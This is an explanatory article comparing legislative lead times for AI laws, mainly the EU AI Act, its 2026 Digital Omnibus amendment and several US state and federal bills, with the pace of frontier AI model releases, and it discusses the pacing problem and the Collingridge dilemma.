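# How long AI laws take compared with how often frontier AI models are released

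## What is being compared, and why?

A major law on artificial intelligence (AI) usually takes years to make, while AI companies release new models every few weeks or months. Comparing the two timescales is meant to show how much the technology changes between the day someone proposes a law and the day people have to obey it.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is one example. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The leading general-purpose language model at the time was GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI had introduced the year before. A user gave GPT-3 a passage of up to roughly 1,500 words, and the model produced a likely continuation. Outside developers had to apply to OpenAI for access. OpenAI released ChatGPT, through which most of the public first used such models, nineteen months after the Commission's proposal.

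Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, although EU lawmakers had by then postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems, which are its strictest rules short of a ban. The most capable model on that date was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or, depending on the test, its Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models of this kind write and run software, operate other programs and work through long tasks with little supervision. Half a year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded that leading systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and that at least 700 million people were using such systems every week. The companies that must now comply sell models like Opus 5, but the officials who wrote the proposal could have tried nothing more advanced than GPT-3.

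### The pacing problem

The general claim behind this case is that technology changes faster than lawmakers can make or revise the law that governs it. This is called the pacing problem. Its best-known source is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book by three Arizona State University professors, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, which grew out of their Pacing Project. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) also credit an earlier article by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), and define the problem as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up.

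In his own chapter of the 2011 book, Gary Marchant argues that technology is speeding up and that legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts have slowed down in recent decades. Either trend alone would widen the gap, but later writers tend to remember only the first. His evidence for that one is a set of growth curves for computing power, DNA sequencing, internet connections and nanotechnology patents, among others.

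One of Marchant's examples is a US air pollution statute. Congress set requirements for meeting an ozone standard without allowing for the standard to change, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. The conflict was foreseeable, so the fault lay at least partly in the drafting, and legislating faster might not have prevented it. Besides ways to make law quickly, Marchant's remedies therefore include ways to revise it, such as sunset clauses (which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it) and compulsory periodic reviews.

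People often confuse the pacing problem with a related idea, now called the Collingridge dilemma, which the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma in practice, this happens because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups form that have an interest in its continuing and obstruct control.

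Collingridge's dilemma arises because a technology becomes entrenched before people understand its effects. It doesn't depend on speed, so a technology that spread over fifty years could pose it too, and faster legislation would not remove it. A parliament that passed an AI law within a month of April 2021 would have known only GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Carvão and colleagues separate the dilemma from the pacing problem for this or a similar reason. In their account, the dilemma forces policymakers to act under uncertainty, and the pacing problem then makes their position worse. Collingridge did not recommend legislating earlier as the solution. According to Genus and Stirling, his recommendations included keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose errors people can detect and correct.

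The most prominent recent statement of the mismatch is in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review informed by an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues write that the capabilities of the best systems improve significantly from month to month, "while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate, and implement". They conclude that if the technology can change during the policy process, lawmakers have to write rules that address the risks they can see now and also suit systems they cannot yet see.

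Their example is the compute threshold, a legal rule that applies once the computation used to train a model reaches a stated amount. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computation after training, when the model answers questions. A model could therefore become more capable without getting closer to the threshold. Bengio and colleagues also restate Collingridge's difficulty as the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

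This comparison does not show that legislation is too slow. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, and some lawyers accept the mismatch but argue that the law should not try to keep up. Dickinson (2026) writes in *Law Proofing the Future* that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it".

### The stages of a law

A law passes through several stages, so how long it took depends on the stages at which you start and stop counting. The names and procedures differ between the European Union and the United States, but the sequence is much the same.

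| Stage | What happens | In the European Union | In an American legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Officials or legislators study the problem and draft a text | The Commission consults and assesses likely effects | A member's staff draft a bill, often with outside groups |
| Proposal | The text formally enters the legislature | The Commission sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states sit | A member introduces the bill |
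| Adoption | Lawmakers approve the final text | Parliament and Council approve the same text | Both chambers pass the same text and the president or governor signs it |
| Entry into force | The law begins to exist legally | Normally some days after official publication | On signature or on a later date fixed by law |
| Application | A given duty starts to bind people | On one or more dates named in the text | On one or more dates named in the text |
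| First enforcement | An authority first uses the law against someone | The Commission or a national regulator acts | An agency or attorney general acts, or in some cases a private person sues |

A lead time is the time between two named points in a law's life. Six stages make fifteen possible pairs, each with its own lead time, and these measure different things. The time from proposal to adoption reflects how long the legislature argued. The time from adoption to application is mostly a grace period that lawmakers granted so that companies could prepare and regulators could hire staff and write guidance. The time from application to first enforcement depends on the regulator and on whether it notices anyone breaking the rules.

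A law can be quick by one of these measures and slow by another. Measuring the AI Act only up to its adoption in 2024 ends the comparison about two years before Claude Opus 5 existed, so the contrast with GPT-3 is smaller.

The starting point is also hard to date, because preparation rarely has a clear first day. It may begin with a speech, a commissioned study or an unannounced working group. The formal proposal has an official date, so most comparisons begin there, including the one between GPT-3 and Opus 5 above. They therefore leave out the months or years in which officials settled the law's basic design.

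At the other end of the process, entry into force is easily confused with application. A law that has entered into force exists, but its duties may not apply for another year or more, and different duties can have different application dates. In American usage, "effective date" can refer to either entry into force or application. Many bills are never adopted and so have no end date, which means an average over enacted laws leaves them out.

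### Frontier models and three kinds of generation

The other side of the comparison is AI models. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. Its developer makes it by using a large body of data to adjust a very large number of internal values. General-purpose models can perform a wide variety of tasks, whereas older systems did one thing, such as reading handwriting or ranking search results. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available when it is released.

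Whether a model counts as "frontier" depends on how it compares with other models at the time of its release. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but would be nowhere near the frontier today. The label is also much narrower than some others in use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, keeps a list of "notable" models. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model can qualify for this list with more than a thousand academic citations or a training cost above a million dollars, even if it is not among the best. A count of notable models will therefore include many more releases than a count of frontier models.

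Release dates are an imperfect measure of AI progress. A company may give a model to a small group of customers first and to everyone later, so either date could reasonably count as the release. Bengio and colleagues also point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Public releases therefore lag behind what developers can already do, and outsiders mostly cannot measure by how much.

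People who compare lawmaking with AI progress like to count in "generations" of models, and the word has at least three meanings.

The most familiar way to count releases is by flagship generation, meaning a new whole-number model in one developer's main line, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Generations are easy to count and explain. But the company chooses the number, partly for commercial reasons, and it can make several large improvements without changing the number or give a new number to a modest change. The count also covers only one developer, so it misses what competitors release between generations.

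A record-setting model is one that raised the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it appeared. Epoch AI computes a single index score for each model from many benchmarks (standard tests). A count of records includes models from every developer and ignores version numbers, but it treats a gain of half a point the same as a gain of ten points.

The third meaning counts capability doublings instead of models. A capability doubling occurs when some measure of ability doubles, whichever models bring that about. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. Several releases may fall within one doubling, or one release may span more than one. This count tracks changes in ability more directly than a count of releases does, but it depends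 on the measure, because a different set of test tasks could give a different doubling time.

These three measures can easily give different results for the same event. Suppose OpenAI released a GPT-7 that scored slightly below a rival's current model. It would count as a new flagship generation but would not set a record. If the rival then released a minor update that raised its own score slightly, the update would set a record without counting as a flagship generation, and the number of doublings would barely change.

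### A start, an end and a unit

A comparison between lawmaking and model development therefore needs a start point, an end point and a unit. With all three fixed, the arithmetic is simple: take the lead time and count the generations that fall within it, or divide it by the typical interval between generations. (Those two methods agree only if the interval stayed steady. Where releases have sped up, dividing a long lead time by today's interval overstates how many generations really passed.)

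Writers often leave one or more of the three unstated. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) write in the legal publication Lawfare that AI's advances "are outpacing legislative cycles", without stating when a cycle starts or ends or how much advance they are counting. The sentence from Bengio and colleagues is clearer about the legal side, which it measures from drafting to implementation, but "significantly" doesn't specify an amount. Surveys of opinion are similarly imprecise. *Governing rapid technological change (2025)* polled experts on European AI governance in successive rounds and found that most expected AI development to outstrip governments' regulatory capacity within a decade. Capacity covers staff, money and expertise as well as speed, so an expert could agree while thinking that laws arrive quickly enough. One participant observed that the AI Act had taken several years to draft and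 that many people still thought it rushed and premature, which is hard to place on a simple scale from slow to fast.

Some authors use changes of technical paradigm as their unit, rather than any of the three above. Leicht's *A Moving Target* follows the AI Act through such changes, from systems built for particular uses, to general-purpose models, to models that gain ability from extra computation while answering. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a law still fits its subject, and it gives a far smaller number than counting releases, because a paradigm can last through many models.

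## How long has the EU AI Act taken from proposal to application?

The time from proposal to application varies across the EU AI Act because its rules start to apply on different dates. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and its bans on certain uses of AI began to apply 1,383 days later, a little under four years. Its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028. The later date is 2,660 days, or more than seven years, after the proposal.

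The table shows the time from the proposal in months of 30.44 days, the average length of a month. Most dates for the legislative steps come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* of its work on AI. Most application dates come from *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit specialising in data and AI regulation. The first row is the Commission's white paper, a consultation document on its options for regulating AI.

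| Date | Step | Days from proposal | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2020 | Commission publishes its white paper | −427 | −14.0 |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 594 | 19.5 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | 784 | 25.8 |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a provisional deal | 962 | 31.6 |
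| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text | 1,057 | 34.7 |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves the final text | 1,126 | 37.0 |
| 12 July 2024 | Official publication | 1,178 | 38.7 |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | 1,198 | 39.4 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans apply | 1,383 | 45.4 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 1,564 | 51.4 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply; Commission can fine model providers | 1,929 | 63.4 |
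| 2 December 2026 | A new ban, added in 2026, applies | 2,051 | 67.4 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to listed uses | 2,416 | 79.4 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products | 2,660 | 87.4 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 3,390 | 111.4 |

### From white paper to entry into force

The Council and Parliament spent most of the 962 days between the proposal and the deal settling their own positions. The member states' governments took 594 days to agree on the Council's position. Talks between the two institutions could not start until Parliament also had a position, which took another 190 days. The talks (called trilogues because the Commission also takes part) lasted 178 days, less than a fifth of the total, and ended with a three-day session in December 2023. Lawmakers also added rules for general-purpose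 models before the deal.

Another 236 days passed between the deal and entry into force. Lawmakers had settled the main political questions in the deal, but lawyers and translators still had to finish the text in all the EU's official languages, and the Parliament and the Council had to vote on it. The Act entered into force on the twentieth day after publication.

Counting preparation from the white paper adds 14 months, while counting from the Commission's general AI strategy of April 2018 instead adds three years. In October 2020, between the white paper and the proposal, EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear, objective definition of high-risk AI systems. The proposal included a high-risk category, but the Commission did not publish draft guidelines on which systems belong to it until 19 May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

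### Different dates for different companies

Lawmakers staggered the application dates in the 2024 text. Bans on practices such as social scoring, manipulative techniques and emotion recognition at work applied first, six months after the Act entered into force. The Act's penalty provisions did not apply until 2 August 2025, so for half a year companies had to obey the bans but faced no fines under the Act for breaking them.

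Providers of general-purpose models had a longer interval of the same kind. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine them only in August 2026, on the same day the transparency duties began. Companies must now tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, disclose deepfakes and add machine-readable marks to synthetic content, although providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

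The high-risk duties fall into two groups. One covers sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and migration. The other covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or is itself such a product. Sellers of systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt unless they significantly change the design.

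The relevant lead time therefore depends on the company. The Act applies to frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as providers of general-purpose models. Their duties apply from August 2025, 1,564 days after the proposal, and fines from August 2026, 1,929 days after it. For a company selling software that ranks job applicants, the main duties don't apply until day 2,416, whether or not the product uses a frontier model. The seven-year figure overstates the time the EU took to regulate frontier models by two years or more.

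### Why the high-risk duties slipped

Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. In recital 40, lawmakers justify the postponement on the grounds that standards and other guidance arrived late and national authorities were set up late.

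The standards matter because the Act describes its high-risk requirements in general terms. For example, a system has to be suitably accurate and robust, but the Act doesn't specify how to test it. European standards organisations write that detail at the Commission's request, and a company that follows the resulting "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to comply. Without one, a company has to work out its own method and risk a regulator disagreeing with it. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, describes the postponement in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* as partly a way to let companies have the standards before the duties start.

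Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate at least two authorities. A market surveillance authority checks systems on the market, and a notifying authority approves the organisations that certify systems before sale. Almost a year after the deadline, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited number of states had notified the European Commission of their official contact points. Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had done so, while the notifications of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still depended on final national decisions. A state without a notifying authority can't approve certifiers, which can delay the certificates that some high-risk systems need. The Commission listed both late authorities and late certifiers when it proposed the Omnibus.

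The opening recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) refer to the "delayed preparation of standards" and to delays in national governance, but don't explain either. Similar delays are common in EU financial law, where the subject often changes much less. *How long is the EU legislative process?* (2025), an analysis by the international law firm Clifford Chance, reports that supervisors often had tight deadlines for the technical standards a new law needed, and sometimes finished them shortly before the law applied or even afterwards. Member states also missed deadlines for their own implementing rules. These precedents make it more likely that the AI Act's timetable was too optimistic, as other EU timetables have been, though they don't rule out that the pace of AI development also made the standards harder to write.

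Late guidance doesn't automatically delay a legal date. The Act required a code of practice for general-purpose models by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties began, but the duties still began on time. In the financial cases, European supervisors sometimes recommended that national authorities give enforcement a low priority until the missing rules arrived, but the legal date didn't change.

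Postponing the high-risk duties was also a political choice. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the delay as part of a wider Commission campaign to cut regulatory burdens and make European companies more competitive. Several business representatives had asked for a new timeline, while non-governmental organisations and members of the public disputed the need for one. The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Small companies asked mainly for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

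### From a conditional date to fixed dates

The Commission's original plan, dated 19 November 2025, tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other compliance tools instead of setting fixed new dates. The duties would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that the tools were available for the listed uses, and twelve months after for products. If the tools were still missing, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

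If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the tools were ready, the duties for recruitment software would have started on 1 July 2027, five months before the latest possible date. The plan tied the legal deadline to the work that had caused the problem, but a company could not have known its deadline more than six months ahead.

Niestadt records different views among business groups on when the duties should start. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start date linked to standards. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, wanted the duties to start a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, an association of computer and communications companies, asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council chose those two dates in their deal of 7 May 2026. These dates had been the Commission's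 latest possible ones, and fixing them gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start.

Legal 500 concludes that companies should not plan on a further extension, since the dates no longer depend on standards. This is sensible advice but weaker as a forecast, because the old date of 2 August 2026 was also fixed and lawmakers replaced it six days beforehand. They also ask the Commission, in recital 40, to have the supporting measures ready in good time "to avoid further delays". If the standards are late again, lawmakers could use the same argument for postponement in 2027.

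### How much of the delay came from negotiation?

The time from proposal to application divides into four periods, which add up to the totals for the two groups of high-risk duties.

| Period | Listed uses (days) | Products (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to political deal | 962 | 962 |
| Deal to entry into force | 236 | 236 |
| Preparation time in the 2024 text | 731 | 1,096 |
| Postponement by the Omnibus | 487 | 366 |
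| Total | 2,416 | 2,660 |

For the listed uses, the EU will have spent about as long on implementation (1,218 days) as on making the law (1,198 days). For products, implementation takes 55% of the total time. Faster negotiation could therefore have cut the total by at most about half, and probably by much less, since any legislature needs time to read and amend a proposal.

Only the postponement was strictly a delay, because it missed a date that lawmakers had set. It accounts for a fifth of the total time for the listed uses and about a seventh for products. Lawmakers chose the two or three years of preparation deliberately, and because the standards and authorities were so late, a shorter period would presumably have led to a longer postponement. The duties for general-purpose models began as planned, a year and a day after entry into force, so making the law took 77% of the 1,564 days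 from proposal to application.

Calling the first 1,198 days a delay requires some idea of how long an EU law normally takes.

### How other EU laws compare

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, legislative procedures completed in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term took an average of 17 months if they ended at first reading, where Parliament and the Council agree on a text in the first formal round. Those that needed a second reading took an average of 39 months. The Service doesn't define the start and end of a procedure, but the figures presumably cover the time from proposal to adoption.

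Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act at first reading, 37 months passing between the proposal and the Council's final approval. That is more than twice as long as the average first-reading procedure and nearly as long as the average second-reading procedure. Counting to publication instead gives 39 months, so the lack of a defined end point makes little difference. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the averages cover every sort of law, including small technical amendments.

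Clifford Chance used a narrower sample of 46 financial services acts adopted during the 2019–2024 Commission. It specified the interval it measured, from the Commission's proposal to publication in the EU's Official Journal. The acts took 25 months on average, with a range of 2 to 51, and most took between 18 months and three years. The AI Act took 38.7 months over the same interval, about one and a half times the average and slightly longer than most of the acts took. Its text was also much longer, filling 144 pages of the Official Journal compared with an average of 45 for the financial acts.

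The closest comparison within the sample is probably a group of digital finance proposals that the Commission published on 24 September 2020. Among them, a pilot scheme for trading on distributed ledgers took 21 months, rules on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems took 27, and the regulation on markets in crypto-assets took 33. These laws also dealt with new or changing technology, and all of them were quicker than the AI Act, the crypto-assets regulation by only about six months. The AI Act was slow by these standards, but several ordinary financial laws were slower, including a directive on companies that buy and service bank loans, which took 46 months.

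Both averages omit unfinished proposals. In finance alone, Clifford Chance lists 18 proposals that the 2019–2024 Commission passed on to its successor, plus four left over from the pre-2019 Commission, including a European deposit insurance scheme proposed in 2015. The firm also found that lawmakers hurried to agree many texts before Parliament's last session ahead of the June 2024 elections. Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, so the elections may have affected its timing too.

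Neither average includes preparation or implementation, so neither can be compared with the AI Act's seven-year figure. Clifford Chance gives a more comparable figure for the crypto-assets regulation, covering its whole "policy cycle". That cycle began with a Commission action plan in March 2018, followed by more than 30 months of preparation, 33 months of legislation, 18 months of implementation and an 18-month transition period that ended in mid-2026. The firm describes the cycle as longer than seven years, though the four phases add up to a little over eight. The AI Act will have taken 7.8 years from its white paper to the duties for listed uses, and 8.5 years to those for products. Counted from the 2018 AI strategy, which is more like the crypto action plan, the duties for listed uses will have taken more than nine and a half years. A cycle of seven years or longer therefore isn't unique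 to AI, although the AI Act's is on the long side even compared with the crypto regulation's.

### An amendment in 250 days

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force 250 days later, on 27 July 2026. The AI Act took 1,198 days from proposal to entry into force.

The Omnibus was faster at every step. The Council agreed its position after 114 days, compared with 594 for the original Act. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), and the two institutions reached a deal 42 days later, compared with 178 days of trilogues for the original Act. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

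Unless the Omnibus was in force by 2 August 2026, the high-risk duties would start without the standards. Lawmakers therefore provided for it to enter into force on the third day after publication, "as a matter of urgency". The Official Journal published it on 24 July, so a twenty-day wait like the AI Act's would have delayed its entry into force until 13 August.

It was also a smaller task, since lawmakers were amending an existing law and left its basic design alone. The Commission saved more time by skipping a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. According to Niestadt, not everyone accepted this reasoning, and the Commission's consultations were rather brief. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued that the digital omnibus proposals went well beyond targeted changes.

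Other EU laws have moved as quickly as the Omnibus, which took just over eight months from proposal to publication. The five acts in Clifford Chance's sample that responded to the Covid-19 pandemic took between two and nine months. The quickest, an adjustment to banks' capital rules, took 59 days in the spring of 2020. The fastest act unrelated to Covid took seven months and dealt with the disappearance of LIBOR, a widely used interest-rate benchmark. Like the Omnibus, all six acts amended existing laws, and they responded either to an emergency or to a known change in the market. They are good evidence that the EU can revise a law within a year, but much weaker evidence that it could have written the AI Act from scratch in that time.

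The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers added this ban during negotiations on the Commission's proposal, which had not included it. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, 378 days after that proposal, whereas the Act's original bans had taken 1,383 days from proposal to application.

### Enforcement by December 2026

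Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and penalise providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate their models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Omnibus did not change this date. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while lawmakers were still negotiating that the proposed delay concerned high-risk systems and did not directly affect the powers over model providers.

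The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, first used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. On 24 August 2026 it sent formal requests for information to model providers, with extra questions for those whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk. This account comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. He contrasts the requests with the very cooperative supervision that came before. If the requests count as the first enforcement, it came 1,951 days after the proposal. That is a generous definition of enforcement, since a request for information may lead to a fine, a quiet correction or nothing.

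The Office's resources may limit how quickly it goes further. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers began. Lawfare cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the staff supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* cites a Commission official who said the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers, which suggests that it did not plan to begin with fines.

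National authorities and the AI Office are both responsible for enforcing the new ban on sexual images, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The guidelines on how to apply the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

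## How long do American AI bills take, and how many never finish?

Most American AI bills don't pass. Those that became law took between two weeks and about nine months to be signed, and their duties start between 8 and 22 months after introduction. The EU AI Act took 39 months just to enter into force.

The table covers seven bills. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act deal with the safety of frontier models. Colorado's SB 24-205 and its replacement, SB 26-189, deal with AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA, or HB 149) bans a short list of harmful uses. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request.

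The Colorado dates come from the Colorado General Assembly's bill histories, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Most of the California and Texas dates come from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, in *CA SB1047* (2024), *CA SB53* (2025) and *TX HB149* (2025).

| Bill | Introduced | Final vote | Signed | Duties apply | Introduction to signature | Signature to application | Total |
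|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 7 Feb 2024 | 29 Aug 2024 | Vetoed 29 Sept 2024 | Never | 235 days (to veto) | – | – |
| California SB 53 | 7 Jan 2025 | 13 Sept 2025 | 29 Sept 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 265 days | 94 days | 359 days |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | 10 Apr 2024 | 8 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | 1 Feb 2026 (original date) | 37 days | 625 days | 662 days |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 May 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 13 days | 232 days | 245 days |
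| Texas TRAIGA | 14 Mar 2025 | 30 May 2025 | 22 June 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 100 days | 193 days | 293 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | June 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | About 9 months | About 12 months | About 22 months |
| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act | 16 Jan 2025 | 28 Apr 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 19 May 2026 (platforms) | 123 days | 365 days | 488 days |

Dates like these are easy to misread. The Colorado legislature lists 17 May 2024 as the "effective" date of SB 24-205 because the act became law when the governor signed it that day, but its requirements did not apply until 2026. A researcher who used that date as the end point would get a lead time of 37 days instead of 662. Bill trackers also contain errors. Plural Policy's *HB 149* (2025) lists the Texas bill as introduced on 24 April 2025, one day after the House passed it.

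### Session calendars

Most American state legislatures meet for a fixed session, and a bill that hasn't passed when the session ends usually dies. Colorado's session lasts 120 days. Sponsors introduced SB 24-205, which the National Law Review calls the first general state AI law, on 10 April 2024, four weeks before the session ended. The Senate passed it on 3 May. The House took it up the same day, amended it in committee and passed it five days later, on 8 May, the last day of the session. The Senate accepted the House's changes that day.

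Texas holds a regular session only every other year, and the 2025 session ended on 2 June (Houston Community College, *HCC 89th Legislative Session Final Report*, 2025). A House committee heard testimony on TRAIGA on 26 March and approved a rewritten version a week later (Texas Legislature, *Summary of Committee Action*, 2025). The House agreed to the Senate's amendments on 30 May, three days before the session closed. If the bill had not passed by the end of the session, it would normally have had to start again in January 2027.

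California's sessions last two years, but a bill has to meet deadlines within each year. It must leave its first chamber by about the end of May to stay on schedule. Bills that would cost the state money go onto a "suspense file", and an appropriations committee decides on the whole file in a single hearing. On 29 August 2025, for example, the California Assembly Appropriations Committee passed a bill on insurance data, held one on mobile home parks (which normally ends a bill) and made one on water a "two-year bill", which has to wait until the following year (*Preliminary Results*, 2025). The Senate's appropriations committee put SB 1047 on its suspense file on 6 May 2024 and released it ten days later.

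These deadlines gave SB 1047 and SB 53 almost the same timetable, although SB 1047 was far more controversial. The Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024 and SB 53 on 28 May 2025. Each bill got its final vote in the last days of that year's sitting, and Governor Gavin Newsom made his decision on 29 September in both years. SB 53 took 30 days longer from introduction to decision only because Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, introduced it a month earlier in the year.

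California's governor also has a deadline. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills that the legislature sent to Governor Newsom as the 2024 session closed, and he had until 30 September to sign or veto them. This stage can take longer in New York, where the legislature can hold a bill for months after the vote before formally sending it to the governor, and the two sides often use the time to negotiate changes. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the act was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in October (MultiState, 2025). She signed it in December.

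The time from introduction to signature is therefore a poor measure of how hard a law was to make. Many EU proposals carry over past an election, so the time recorded for a difficult one keeps growing. A difficult American bill expires at the end of the session. Its sponsor can reintroduce it in the next one, but it gets a new number and introduction date, so the count restarts from zero.

### After the signature

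For every enacted bill in the table except SB 53, more than half of the lead time came after the signature. The share was 66% for TRAIGA, 75% for the TAKE IT DOWN Act and 94% for Colorado's original law. Legislators have little control over the length of a session, but they can choose any start date for a law's duties.

SB 53 is the exception because most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they pass. Newsom signed it in late September, so developers had 94 days to prepare. TRAIGA also took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act and Colorado's replacement law are due to follow on 1 January 2027. Legislators seem to choose these dates at least as much for convenience as for how long companies need to prepare.

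Companies and regulators need some time to prepare for a new law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's ban on publishing nonconsensual intimate images applied immediately, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process. Colorado's replacement law requires the state attorney general to adopt detailed rules on some of the duties by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. Those rules were still drafts in September 2026, according to the National Law Review. Companies may therefore have very little time to study the final rules before they must comply, as happened on a larger scale with the EU's standards.

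Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, as Workforce Bulletin reported. He was treating the 625 days after his signature as time to keep legislating. The EU argued over its Act for 962 days, reached a deal and then gave companies time to prepare, whereas Colorado passed its law in 28 days and had most of the argument afterwards. Comparing only the time to adoption would make Colorado look more than thirty times faster, which is misleading given what happened to the law.

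Congress can also change when a state's law applies. When Governor Greg Abbott signed TRAIGA, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, and states that disobeyed would have lost federal money. In a statement filed with the act, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Abbott told state agencies to protect that funding if the ban became law. Congress rejected the ban, so TRAIGA took effect on schedule.

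### When did SB 53 begin?

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and its duties began 359 days later. Most people who call SB 53 a quick law are counting from that introduction. Counted from 7 February 2024, when he introduced the earlier SB 1047, the process took 694 days, or nearly 23 months.

The argument for the earlier start is that the same senator used both bills to try to regulate the same companies over the same risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, begins its account with SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill and then convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models, so California's government was still working on the issue during the months when no bill existed. Tech Policy Press' *California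 Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* also dates the start of the process to February 2024.

However, it's a stretch to say that SB 53 took two years, because it is quite different from SB 1047, the bill California rejected first. As first written, SB 1047 would have made developers test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities. SB 53 puts a much lighter burden on large developers, who must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

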